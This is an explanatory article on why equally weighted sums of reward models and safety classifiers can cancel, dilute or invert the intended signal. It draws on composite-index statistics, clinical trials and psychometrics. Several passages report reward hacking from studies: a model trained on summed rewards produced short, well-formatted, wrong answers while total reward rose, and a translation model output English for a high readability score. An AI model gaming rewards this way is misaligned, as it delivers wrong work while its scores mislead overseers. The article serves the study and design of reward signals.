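# How intended signals cancel when reward models and safety classifiers are combined with equal weights

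## What does it mean for a combined score to lose its signal?

A composite is a single number made by adding or averaging several scores, called components. Developers of large language models use composites to choose between a model's responses, train the model and block harmful text. The target is the property the developer wants the composite to measure, and the intended signal is the part of the scores that varies with the target. A composite loses its signal when the target changes but the composite barely changes, or changes in the wrong direction, even though each component works as well as it did alone.

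Economists who build country indices and statisticians who design clinical trials have both encountered versions of this failure, but it has no common name. Much of the relevant work on language models dates from 2026. The algebra from the older fields applies to any scores, but their practical experience applies to language models only by analogy.

### The scores and their uses

Developers train a reward model to score responses as people would. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a scoring function r so that the probability of people preferring response a to response b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about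 88%. Since the formula uses only differences, adding 100 to every score would fit the annotators' choices equally well. Reward scores therefore have no natural zero, and a 3 from one reward model may not mean the same as a 3 from another.

A safety classifier scores text for some kind of harm. The classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) give scores between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold score at which a text counts as harmful. One option is to maximise the sum of the share of harmful texts caught and the share of harmless texts let through. A more cautious developer can set the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful text, which catches every harmful text in the test set but usually raises more false alarms. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), safety classifiers can check both the user's prompt and the language model's output, and may also name a category of harm.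 In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the classifier filters requests before they reach the language model, and those judged unsafe get a standard refusal instead.

Some components are simpler than either of these. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its first reasoning model on two rule-based scores. One measured whether the final answer was correct, and the other whether the response put its reasoning inside the required tags. The company added the two with equal weight.

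Developers put composites to three uses, and each use depends on a different feature of the number.

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes the method as widely used. The scores affect the result only by determining which response ranks first.

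In training, the score determines each response's advantage, which is how much better that response scored than the alternatives. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write such a response again, and a negative one makes it less likely. What counts is the gaps between scores. (Many methods also rescale the gaps within each group of responses to one prompt, a step called group normalisation, which has complications of its own.)

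Flagging compares the score with a fixed threshold, so the score's level matters. If one component starts scoring every text 0.3 too high, best-of-n still picks the same responses and the score gaps used in training stay the same, but the filter may block harmless requests.

### Adding scores together

With k components x₁ to xₖ, the composite is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The numbers w are the nominal weights. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives this formula for combining reward models and two reasons to combine them. First, any one reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a language model trained too hard against it gets worse at the real task. Using several reward models should narrow that mismatch. Second, separate models can cover separate qualities, such as factual accuracy and completeness. Equal weighting sets every w to 1, which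 gives a sum, or to 1/k, which gives an average. Both rank responses identically.

The scores being combined are rarely in the same units. The table below gives invented data for five responses, each with a score from a helpfulness reward model and a safety score (higher means safer).

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Raw sum | Helpfulness, standardised | Safety, standardised | Standardised sum |
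|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| D | 6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| E | 8 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The raw sum ranks the responses in the same order as helpfulness alone. Safety has the same nominal weight but doesn't affect the order, because its scores vary a tenth as much.

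Standardisation removes the difference in units. The developer subtracts the component's mean (5 for helpfulness, 0.5 for safety) from each score and divides the result by the component's standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the mean (2 and 0.2). Each component then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer could instead use ranks or stretch every component to run from 0 to 1, but *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) notes that ranks discard how far apart the scores were and that stretching makes the result sensitive to outliers.

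Covariance measures whether two components rise and fall together. It is the average, across responses, of the product of each component's difference from its mean. When it is positive, high scores on one component tend to go with high scores on the other. Here it is −0.24, but its size depends on the units of the scores. Correlation is the covariance of the standardised scores, and it always lies between −1 and 1. Here it is −0.6, so the more helpful responses tend to score as less safe. In the last column, D, the second most helpful of the five responses, ties with A, the least helpful. If the correlation were −1, all five standardised sums would be zero.

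### Why equal weights

Developers use equal weights mainly because they lack labels. They could fit the weights by regression if they had a few thousand responses with a trustworthy measurement of the target for each. But the target is usually something like "a response that a careful person would endorse", and nobody has those measurements for it. Developers could set the weights by hand, but that takes a long search, and they would still have nothing to check the result against.

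Equal weights also look neutral, but they imply that every variable is worth the same. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who rank countries, makes this point and warns that equal weights can hide the lack of an empirical basis for choosing. It also reports that most composite indicators use them. One advantage is that they are easy to explain. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* lists equal weighting among the popular methods and asks index builders to consider how they will communicate their weights.

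*Ratings and rankings* (2011) criticises published indices because users read equal weights as equal importance, when a variable's real influence depends on its spread and its correlations. Standardising the variables first may not solve this. Beauducel and Kock (2026) show in *Purely analytic composites* that correlations alone can leave standardised components with unequal shares of the composite's variance (their effective weights).

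### Cancellation, dilution and compensation

A sum of sound components can go wrong in three ways, which people easily confuse. The table gives an invented pair of responses for each.

| Problem | Response | Component scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Vague warning | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.0 |
| | Plain warning | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Dilution | Plain warning, short | 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −3 |
| | Vague warning, long | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
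| Compensation | Correct, untidy, too long | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| | Wrong, tidy, short | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |

In cancellation, a change in the target moves the component scores in opposite directions. Suppose a user asks about cleaning products, and the target is a plain warning about which two must never be mixed. A helpfulness model scores the plain warning higher than a vague one, but a safety classifier scores it as less safe because it names a toxic gas and explains how it forms. The rise and fall are equal, so both responses sum to 1.0. Best-of-n sampling on the sum then has no basis for selecting the plain warning, training doesn't push the model towards it, and no threshold can separate the two responses. If the safety score had fallen further, to 0.1, the vague answer would have had the higher sum.

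Developers who train reward models with opposed goals do not always add the models' scores together. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model for its later system, but according to *DeepSeek-R1*, each general query received a reward from only one of them.

Clinical trials supply the closest parallel. A composite end point usually records whether a patient has had any event on a list. It weighs the listed events equally, though it is not literally a sum. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* (Dayan, Grant and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical antibiotic for intensive-care patients that prevents pneumonia and shortens stays but damages kidneys and raises mortality. The composite may show no difference between the groups, and doctors may conclude that the drug does nothing. The paper also gives a milder, real example from SYNTAX, a trial comparing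 bypass surgery with coronary stents. The composite favoured surgery (12.4% of patients had an event within a year, against 17.8% with stents), yet the risk of stroke with stents was a quarter of the risk with surgery.

Negative correlation often accompanies cancellation but differs from it, because correlation describes all the variation in two components, while cancellation concerns only the part that comes from the target. Suppose x₁ = t + s and x₂ = −t + s, where t is the target and s is something unrelated that both components pick up, such as length. If t and s are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is zero, but their sum is 2s, which doesn't depend on the target.

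When the intended signal is diluted, it remains in the sum but is small compared with the variation that other components share. In the table, one of the five components responds to the plain warning and adds one point for it, while the other four respond to length and together change the sum by eight points. If two responses are equally long, the one with the plain warning still scores higher. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials*, a paper on testing treatments for ageing, draws the same distinction between a treatment that influences only some of the items in an index and one that has opposing effects on different items. With enough responses, a diluted signal shows up as a difference in average sums, but an exactly cancelled one never does because that difference is zero.

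Every weighted sum permits compensation, meaning that a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. The OECD handbook points out that the weights are therefore trade-off rates between components and do not measure importance. With equal weights, one extra point for tidiness offsets one lost point for correctness. Developers sometimes want this, but it becomes a problem when some points are much easier to earn than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a language model to work with tools, describes a weighted sum in which the model earned points for grounding an answer in retrieved material whether or not the answer was correct.

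Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, measured the same problem. They trained a model on mathematics with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By subtraction, format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883. The model had settled on short, well-formatted, wrong answers because the format and length points were easier to earn. The sum still rewarded correctness, since a correct answer in the right format and length would have earned 3 points and a wrong one 2. The accuracy signal therefore had not been cancelled, even though accuracy fell as other components rose. The distinction from cancellation is less clear if a tight length limit makes correct answers harder to write,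 because correctness and the length score then conflict.

Usage in the literature is not settled either. *GD²PO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, uses the term "advantage cancellation" for cases where separate rewards push the update on a single response in opposite directions. This can happen whether or not the rewards share a target.

### Why the failure is easy to miss

Developers test each component separately, for the property it was built to measure. In the cleaning-products example, the helpfulness model would pass a test on pairs of more and less helpful responses, and the safety classifier would pass a test on harmful and harmless text. *Beyond Red-Teaming* evaluates its classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from Toxigen, a collection of toxic and benign statements about social groups. That kind of test is reasonable for its purpose, but a classifier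 could get a perfect score on it and still give a low score to every plain warning about bleach. Neither component is faulty, and a developer can complete both tests without comparing the sum of the scores with the target.

Watching the composite score during use does not help much, because it can rise whether the model is getting better or worse. In the run that Yuan and colleagues describe, the total reward climbed while the model got worse. The same thing can happen with a single score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports that on a set of school mathematics problems, the selected response's score kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

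Clinical trial statistics offers a partial remedy. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* recommends analyzing each component separately whenever researchers present a composite, because the composite can mask both benefits and harms. Separate analyses would reveal components that move in opposite directions, provided someone varies the target and tracks each component. The combined system can also be tested as a whole, as *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* does for a filter and a language model. Both checks require a measure of the target that does not come from the composite. In mathematics, the answer key provides one, which is why the fall in accuracy was visible. There is no answer key for "a response that a careful person would endorse", which is why the developer chose equal weights.

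## Why do equal weights not give components equal influence?

Standardising components gives them equal spreads but does not change their correlations. With three or more components, these correlations can make one component dominate the sum and leave another with no influence.

### The variance of a weighted sum

A composite can rank one response above another only if it varies, so its variance is the quantity to divide among the components. For two components it is

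Var(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂cov(x₁, x₂)

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the components' own variances. Each further component adds its own variance term and a covariance term for every component already in the sum, so the covariances soon outnumber the variances. If ten standardised components all correlate at 0.3, the variance of their sum is 37, of which 10 comes from the components' own variances and 27 from the pairs.

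The formula holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or the components aren't independent. *CorrGRPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, proves that it also holds exactly in any finite group of sampled responses, as long as the variances and covariances are calculated from the same samples with the same divisor.

To find one component's share, collect the terms that involve it. Their total is the covariance of the weighted component with the composite. Dividing by the composite's variance gives the effective weight:

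εᵢ = cov(wᵢxᵢ, y) / Var(y)

Effective weights always add up to 1. *Ratings and rankings* traces them to work by Stanley and Wang in 1968 on psychological testing.

The five invented responses in the previous section show how far effective and nominal weights can differ. Helpfulness had a variance of 4, safety had 0.04, and their covariance was −0.24, so the raw sum has a variance of 4 + 0.04 − 0.48 = 3.56. The effective weight of helpfulness is (4 − 0.24)/3.56, or 1.06, and that of safety is (0.04 − 0.24)/3.56, or −0.06. Both scores have a nominal weight of 1, but responses with a higher raw sum tend to be slightly less safe.

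After standardisation, a component's covariance with the equally weighted sum is its own variance, which is 1, plus the sum of its correlations with the other components. With two components, both covariances are 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the components, so standardising always gives two scores equal effective weights. In the five-response example, each covariance is 0.4 and the variance of the sum is 0.8, so each effective weight is 0.5.

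*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for language-model training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses group normalisation. When the rewards are summed before normalisation, each reward's correlation with the advantage depends on its variance and its covariances with the other rewards.

Their translation experiment shows the effect of unequal spread. They trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. In the training run whose spreads they plot, the readability scores varied more. Training a Llama model on the raw sum of the two rewards raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. One of its outputs was an English sentence, which scored 0.99 for Japanese readability. When each reward was standardised separately,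 accuracy was 0.66 and readability 0.69. A separate language model acting as judge preferred this version's output to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the version trained on the raw sum.

Standardising two rewards makes them contribute evenly. With three or more, the formula given by Ichihara and colleagues shows that this holds only if every reward's correlations with the others add up to the same number, as they do when all the rewards are uncorrelated. They conclude that standardising makes all rewards contribute evenly, but their experiment had only two.

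### A safety score with no influence

Suppose a developer adds three standardised scores, one for safety and two for style. The safety score has a correlation of −0.5 with each style score, so safer responses tend to score worse on style. The two style scores have a correlation of +0.5 with each other.

| Component | Correlation with safety | Correlation with style A | Correlation with style B | Covariance with the sum | Effective weight |
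|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Style A | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Style B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The safety score makes up a third of the formula, yet knowing the sum says nothing about whether a response is safer than average.

Suppose a developer uses best-of-n sampling to choose the response with the highest sum from 16 independent samples. Assume also that the three scores are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. The highest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so this selection raises each component by an average of about 1.77 standard deviations times its correlation with the sum. For each style score that correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the score rises by about 1.25 standard deviations. Safety has zero correlation with the sum,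 so its average does not rise. Selecting on safety alone would raise it by about 1.77 standard deviations.

The safety score does still affect which response wins. If two responses have identical style scores, the safer one always has the higher sum. Responses selected on the sum are about 0.83 standard deviations safer than their style scores would predict. But they also tend to have high style scores, which predict a safety score about 0.83 standard deviations below average. The two effects cancel exactly, so the selected responses are no safer than average.

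A small change in the correlations can make the effective weight negative. If safety correlates at −0.6 with each style score, its covariance with the sum is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The variance of the sum falls to 1.6, and the effective weight of safety becomes −0.125. Selecting the best of 16 responses by the sum now lowers safety by about 0.28 standard deviations. This can happen even if the safety score is as accurate as before and its nominal weight is unchanged.

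### Measuring importance in published indices

These examples are invented, but people who build country and university rankings have looked for the same problem in real data. *Ratings and rankings* introduces the problem with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration when she scores her staff. The paper measures each variable's importance by its squared correlation with the composite.

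In one version of the example, publications have a variance of 7, teaching and administration each have a variance of 1, and all three are uncorrelated. The importance of publications is then 0.778, against 0.016 for each of the others. Standardising would remove that imbalance. In the other version, the variables are already standardised, but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7. Publications then have an importance of 0.227, while teaching and administration have 0.657 each, almost three times as much.

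The effective weights for the same case are 0.23, 0.39 and 0.39. The imbalance looks milder than it does with the squared measure because effective weights are proportional to each component's covariance with the sum. Those covariances are 1, 1.7 and 1.7, and squaring turns the ratio of 1.7 into 2.9. Both measures are correct, so whether one component is "three times as important" as another depends on which is used.

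For real data, the paper uses a more general measure, Karl Pearson's correlation ratio:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Here E[y | xᵢ] is the average composite score among cases that share a given value of component i. To estimate Sᵢ, an analyst fits a curve to the composite plotted against the component, then divides the variance of the fitted values by the composite's variance. Sᵢ is the fraction by which the composite's variance would fall, on average, if the component were held fixed. When the best-fitting curve is a straight line, Sᵢ equals the squared correlation between the component and the composite.

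One of the paper's two objections to effective weights is that they capture only straight-line relationships. A composite can have a curved relationship with a component even when the formula is a plain sum, because the other components may have curved relationships with that component. In the Sustainable Society Index, a ranking of 151 countries, the personal development component has an importance of 0.05 with a straight-line fit and 0.14 with a curved one. That difference is a good reason to plot the data before trusting an effective weight.

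The other objection is that effective weights can be negative, so they cannot be portions of the variance in any ordinary sense. This is true, but correlation ratios are not portions either, since they add up to 1.54 in the dean's second case. A correlation ratio is also never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of a component's influence. In the three-score example with correlations of −0.6, safety has a correlation ratio of 0.025, but a component with a weak positive correlation with the sum could have the same value. A developer needs the sign to know whether the composite tends to fall as safety rises.

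*Ratings and rankings* applies the correlation ratio to six published indices. For each index, it uses a component with the largest nominal weight as a reference, then compares every other component's stated and measured importance, both relative to the reference. The table shows the component with the largest gap in each index, with measured ratios calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Index | Component, and the reference | Stated ratio | Measured ratio | Gap |
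|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable world, against use of resources | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Human Development Index 2009 | School enrolment, against income | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Times Higher Education ranking 2008 | Recruiters' opinions, against academics' opinions | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Shanghai university ranking 2008 | Size-adjusted performance, against articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
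| Index of African Governance | Human development, against rule of law | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Human Development Index 2010 | Life expectancy, against income | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, life expectancy had three times the weight of school enrolment, but their correlation ratios were almost the same (0.80 and 0.81). All four components correlated at 0.70 or more with one another, so each ranked countries in much the same order, and the paper calls the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, some components were negatively correlated, with the lowest correlation at −0.62. Two components with the same weight had correlation ratios of 0.64 and 0.06.

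Only the Index of African Governance was an equally weighted average of its components. The 2010 Human Development Index also used equal weights, but it multiplied its three components and took the cube root. The estimates for the African index are uncertain, and its gap could be from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on how closely the fitted curves follow the data.

*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) gives a clearer case with equal weights. The Good Country Index averages 125 countries' ranks on seven components, including science, culture, and international peace and security. Equally important components would each have a share of 0.143, but culture had 0.235 and peace and security had 0.017. Peace and security was negatively correlated with all six other components, and countries that did better on it tended to have slightly lower overall scores.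 This component is the closest published parallel to the safety score in the three-score example.

Becker and colleagues also split the correlation ratio into two parts. They predict a component from all the others and keep the remainder that the prediction misses. The uncorrelated part is the share of the composite's variance that this remainder explains, and the correlated part is the rest of the correlation ratio. In the three-score example with correlations of −0.5, the uncorrelated part is 1/3 for every score. The correlated part adds 1/6 for each style score and subtracts 1/3 for safety, so safety's correlation ratio is zero. The correlated part was also negative for peace and security. Becker and colleagues regard a negative correlated part as a sign of a conceptual problem with a component, and suggest that index builders should usually avoid negative correlations. Developers who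 combine safety with helpfulness may be unable to avoid them.

### When no positive weights will do

*Ratings and rankings* shows that changing the nominal weights often cannot give every component its intended importance unless some weights are negative.

If the components are linearly related, exactly one set of weights adding up to 1 makes their correlations with the composite positive and in the intended proportions. These weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹g, where Σ is the components' covariance matrix and g lists each component's intended relative correlation multiplied by its standard deviation. If any of these weights is negative, no set of positive weights can produce correlations in those proportions.

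Suppose that a developer combines three standardised scores and wants them to have equal influence, measured by each score's correlation with the composite. Score x₁ correlates at 0.8 with both x₂ and x₃, which correlate with each other at only 0.4. With equal weights, x₁ has too much influence, so the developer lowers its weight, eventually to zero. The composite is now x₂ + x₃, but it still correlates more strongly with x₁ (0.96) than with x₂ or x₃ (0.84 each). The developer can reduce the influence of x₁ further only by subtracting it. The three scores have equal influence when their weights are in the proportions −1, 1 and 1.

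The paper tests the five of the six indices that are weighted averages. Four of them would need at least one negative weight for their components to have the stated importance. The exception is the Sustainable Society Index, which had the largest gap between stated and actual importance. Its developers could have closed that gap by giving sustainable world a weight of 0.41 and use of resources 0.16. So the size of a gap doesn't indicate whether new weights can close it.

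Becker and colleagues found the same obstacle in the Resource Governance Index, which rates 58 countries on how openly they manage oil, gas and mining. Its developers wanted reporting practices to count for 40% and each of the other three components for 20%, but the measured share of reporting practices was 30%. Reaching 40% would require a weight of 1.30 on reporting practices and −0.46 on safeguards and quality controls, so a country would lose points for better safeguards. When the researchers allowed only positive weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices, but the share of reporting practices still reached only 37% because the other components were correlated with it.

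Negative weights achieve equal importance in a statistical sense, but few developers would accept them for a quality they want more of. A negative weight on a safety score would make the composite prefer the less safe of two otherwise identical responses. (Methods that correct for correlation automatically can produce such weights too.)

### What is a weight supposed to mean?

These results are failures only if the developer wanted the components to have equal influence. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that a weight can have at least three meanings, which require different sums.

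A weight can be the rate at which one component's score trades off against another's, as the OECD handbook describes. Correlation between the components does not change this rate.

Alternatively, the developer can replace the scores with uncorrelated versions, each as close as possible to its original, and apply the weights to those. This prevents variation shared by several scores from being counted once for each of them.

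Finally, a weight can represent how strongly the component should correlate with the composite. *Ratings and rankings* interprets the stated importance of an index's components this way.

The table applies each meaning to the three-score example with correlations of −0.5. The developer's stated weights are equal throughout. Gains are in standard deviations for best-of-16 selection, assuming the scores are jointly normal.

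| What equal weights mean | Multipliers for safety, style A, style B | Gain in safety | Gain in each style score | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prices | 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Equal weights on decorrelated parts | 1.4, 1, 1 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 2.40 |
| Equal correlations with the composite | 1.67, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.26 |

The weights can reasonably be read as how much a point on each score is worth. If a point of safety really is worth the same as a point of either style score, then the plain sum is the value of a response, and best-of-16 on that sum picks the most valuable of the 16. Safety fails to rise only because, among the responses this model writes, points are easier to gain through style. The correlations describe the responses the model produces, not what the developer values, and any adjustment for them lowers the total, as the last column shows. On this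 reading, an effective weight of zero is informative but isn't an error.

Developers who use equal weights because they lack labels probably have not decided how much of one reward they would give up for another. Standardising also changes this trade-off. Olaleye and colleagues show that training on a sum of standardised rewards amounts to dividing each reward's weight by its standard deviation. In the five-response example, where the standard deviations were 2 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, one raw point of safety becomes worth ten raw points of helpfulness. A developer might want that ratio, but it comes from the spread of scores in one sample of responses, and another sample would give a different ratio.

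The choice of what "influence" means can affect a large part of the composite. Olaleye and colleagues trained a small language model to call software tools, using two, three or four rewards with unequal weights. From the correlations they logged, they calculated that the covariance terms would make up 34%, 49% and 57% of the variance of the standardised sum. Those shares are probably higher than in many other systems, because the researchers set every secondary reward to zero whenever the accuracy reward was not positive, which made the rewards rise and fall together.

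They prefer to weight the decorrelated parts because a weight of 0.3 on length should not grow just because longer responses also tend to be more accurate. That argument is strongest when two scores overlap. If both style scores respond to the same politeness, a weight of 1 on each amounts to a weight of 2 on politeness, which the developer may not have intended. But two scores can also correlate because separate good qualities tend to occur together, as clear writing and sound reasoning might. A response with both qualities deserves credit for both, and removing the shared variation would take away some of that credit. The correlation can be the same in both cases, so the developer has to find out what the scores respond to.

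## When does an equally weighted sum stop tracking its target, and when is it safe?

Effective weights cannot show whether a composite measures what the developer wants, because their formula does not include the target. Two components can have exactly equal influence on a sum that barely tracks the target. To check how well it does, the developer needs the composite's correlation with the target.

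### The composite's correlation with the target

The covariance of a sum with the target t is the sum of its parts' covariances with t. Dividing by the standard deviations of the composite and the target turns it into a correlation:

corr(y, t) = [w₁cov(x₁, t) + … + wₖcov(xₖ, t)] / (σ_y σ_t)

When the components are standardised and equally weighted, this becomes

corr(y, t) = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / √(k + k(k − 1)ρ̄)

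where rᵢ is component i's correlation with the target and ρ̄ is the average correlation between pairs of components. The top of the fraction is the intended signal that survives the addition, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the sum. Cancellation makes the top small, while dilution makes the bottom large. The table works through an invented case of each.

| | Cancellation | Dilution |
|---|---|---|
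| Components' correlations with the target | 0.5, −0.3 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| Correlations between components | −0.2 | 0.9 between the two irrelevant ones, otherwise 0 |
| Sum of the correlations with the target | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation of the sum | 1.26 | 2.19 |
| **Equal sum's correlation with the target** | **0.16** | **0.27** |
| First component alone | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Best possible weights | 0.54 | 0.60 |

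In the cancellation case, both components have an effective weight of 0.5, so a check on influence would not reveal a problem. The best weights are 0.46 and −0.21, but the developer does not need those exact numbers. Almost all the lost accuracy comes from giving the second component the wrong sign, and subtracting it with the same weight as the first already gives a correlation of 0.52.

In the dilution case, no component has the wrong sign. The two irrelevant components add nothing to the numerator of the correlation, and because they rise and fall together, they increase the denominator more than two independent components would. If they were independent, the sum's correlation with the target would be 0.35. With ten irrelevant components, it would be 0.18 if they were independent and 0.06 if every pair of them correlated at 0.9.

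Under the same normality assumption, best-of-16 selection raises the target by about 1.77 standard deviations times these correlations. In the cancellation case, the equal sum improves the target by 0.28 standard deviations, while the first component alone would improve it by 0.88. In the dilution case, the equal sum improves it by 0.48 and the first component alone would improve it by 1.06.

Connolly (1979), in *A Measurement Model Approach to the Construction of Simple Linear Composite Measures*, gives a model that separates the two failures. He writes each component as

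xᵢ = aᵢt + cᵢm + eᵢ

where m is something irrelevant that several components pick up and eᵢ is an error peculiar to component i. In an equally weighted sum, the target is multiplied by the total of the a's and the irrelevant source by the total of the c's. Cancellation means that the a's add up to roughly zero. Dilution means that their total is sound but the total of the c's is large beside it.

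Adding more components of the same kind averages out their separate errors but not m. If every a and c is 1 and the target varies as much as m, the sum's correlation with the target cannot exceed 0.71, however many components the developer adds. Components that agree with each other may still be measuring m instead of the target. Connolly considers two measures that correlate at 0.71. Their sum is excellent if each correlates at 0.84 with the target, but worthless if both measure only m.

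### The case for equal weights

Psychologists have defended equal weights for decades, with good evidence. Much of it concerns how a university or clinic should combine several scores to predict an outcome. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares "proper" models, whose weights are fitted to the outcome, with "improper" models, whose weights are set some other way. The simplest improper model uses equal weights.

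One of his examples predicts how faculty later rated 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon, using each student's entrance exam result, undergraduate grades and college selectivity. An equally weighted sum of the standardised scores correlated at 0.48 with the ratings. Regression weights fitted on half the students and tested on the rest gave a correlation of 0.38. The admissions committee's own judgements correlated at 0.19, although only 23 students had usable committee ratings.

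Dawes also summarises results from other data. The figures are correlations with the outcome.

| Outcome | Data | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students, 10 scores | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings | 111 students, 3 scores | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
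| Value of an ellipse, set by a formula | 3 dimensions | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time. They also beat regression on new cases for both groups of students, but did clearly worse than regression on the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients per predictor. This is consistent with Dawes's rule of thumb that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights on new data. With fewer cases, regression fits noise in the sample.

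Simulations from the 1970s place the crossover in a similar range of sample sizes, though their estimates differ. *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights* (Ayres, 2020) reviews several of them. Schmidt found that fitted weights needed about 200 cases to outperform equal weights, while Dorans and Drasgow found that fitted weights began to match equal weights at about 120. Claudy found that equal weights did better in 16 of 18 simulated populations when the sample had only 20 cases. In Ayres's own simulations, fitted weights improved relative to equal weights as the sample grew and as the predictors differed more in their correlations with the outcome.

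*The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) describes a regression that avoids the choice between equal and fitted weights by penalising departures from the plain sum. The weights stay nearly equal when there is little data and can move apart when there is more.

Dawes argues that equal weights can work because weights that are somewhat wrong produce almost the same ranking as the best ones, so the sum loses little accuracy. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80.

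A related result from 1975, by Einhorn and Hogarth, bounds the damage. As McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, presents it, when every pair of k components has the same correlation ρ, the squared correlation between the equal sum and the best sum is at least

[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The worst case is when only one component should get any weight. For three components that correlate at 0.5, the squared correlation between the equal sum and the best weighted sum is at least 2/3, so the two sums correlate at about 0.82 or more. This limits the loss of accuracy, because the equal sum's correlation with the target is the best sum's correlation with the target multiplied by the correlation between the two sums. Even so, Einhorn and Hogarth did not recommend equal weights when a large sample shows that the true weights differ.

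Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, goes further and argues that unequal weights are rarely worth using for prediction. He recommends reversing predictors where necessary so that higher scores predict higher outcomes, discarding any whose direction is unclear, then standardising the rest and adding them up.

### Corrections to Wainer's bound

Wainer supports the recipe with an "equal weights theorem", which assumes uncorrelated, standardised predictors whose true regression weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Using a weight of 0.5 for a predictor whose true weight is β loses (β − 0.5)² of the outcome's variance. Wainer concluded that the expected loss for k predictors is less than k/96 of the variance, or about 2.1% for two predictors.

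The correct figure is k/48, twice Wainer's. His proof adds up the squared errors across the interval but mistakenly does not divide by the interval's length, 0.5. Connolly credits the 1978 correction to Laughlin. McClelland's report from the same year still repeats the 2.1%.

A more serious problem is that the theorem's assumptions cannot hold for more than three predictors, as Rozeboom (1979) proves in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*. The squares of the true weights add up to the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain, which cannot exceed 1. If the weights average 0.5, their squares average at least 0.25, so four predictors would leave no variance for random error in the outcome. With so few predictors, the corrected expected loss is about 6% of the outcome's variance.

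Neither correction overturns the practical finding. Rozeboom agrees that equal weights are often close to the best ones, and his analysis makes it clearer when they are not. For uncorrelated components with equal variances, the correlation between an equal sum and a weighted sum is 1/√(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If the best weights are 3, 2 and 1, the equal sum correlates at 0.93 with the best sum. Changing only the signs lowers the correlation to 0.62 for weights of 3, 2 and −1, and to zero for 3, −2 and −1.

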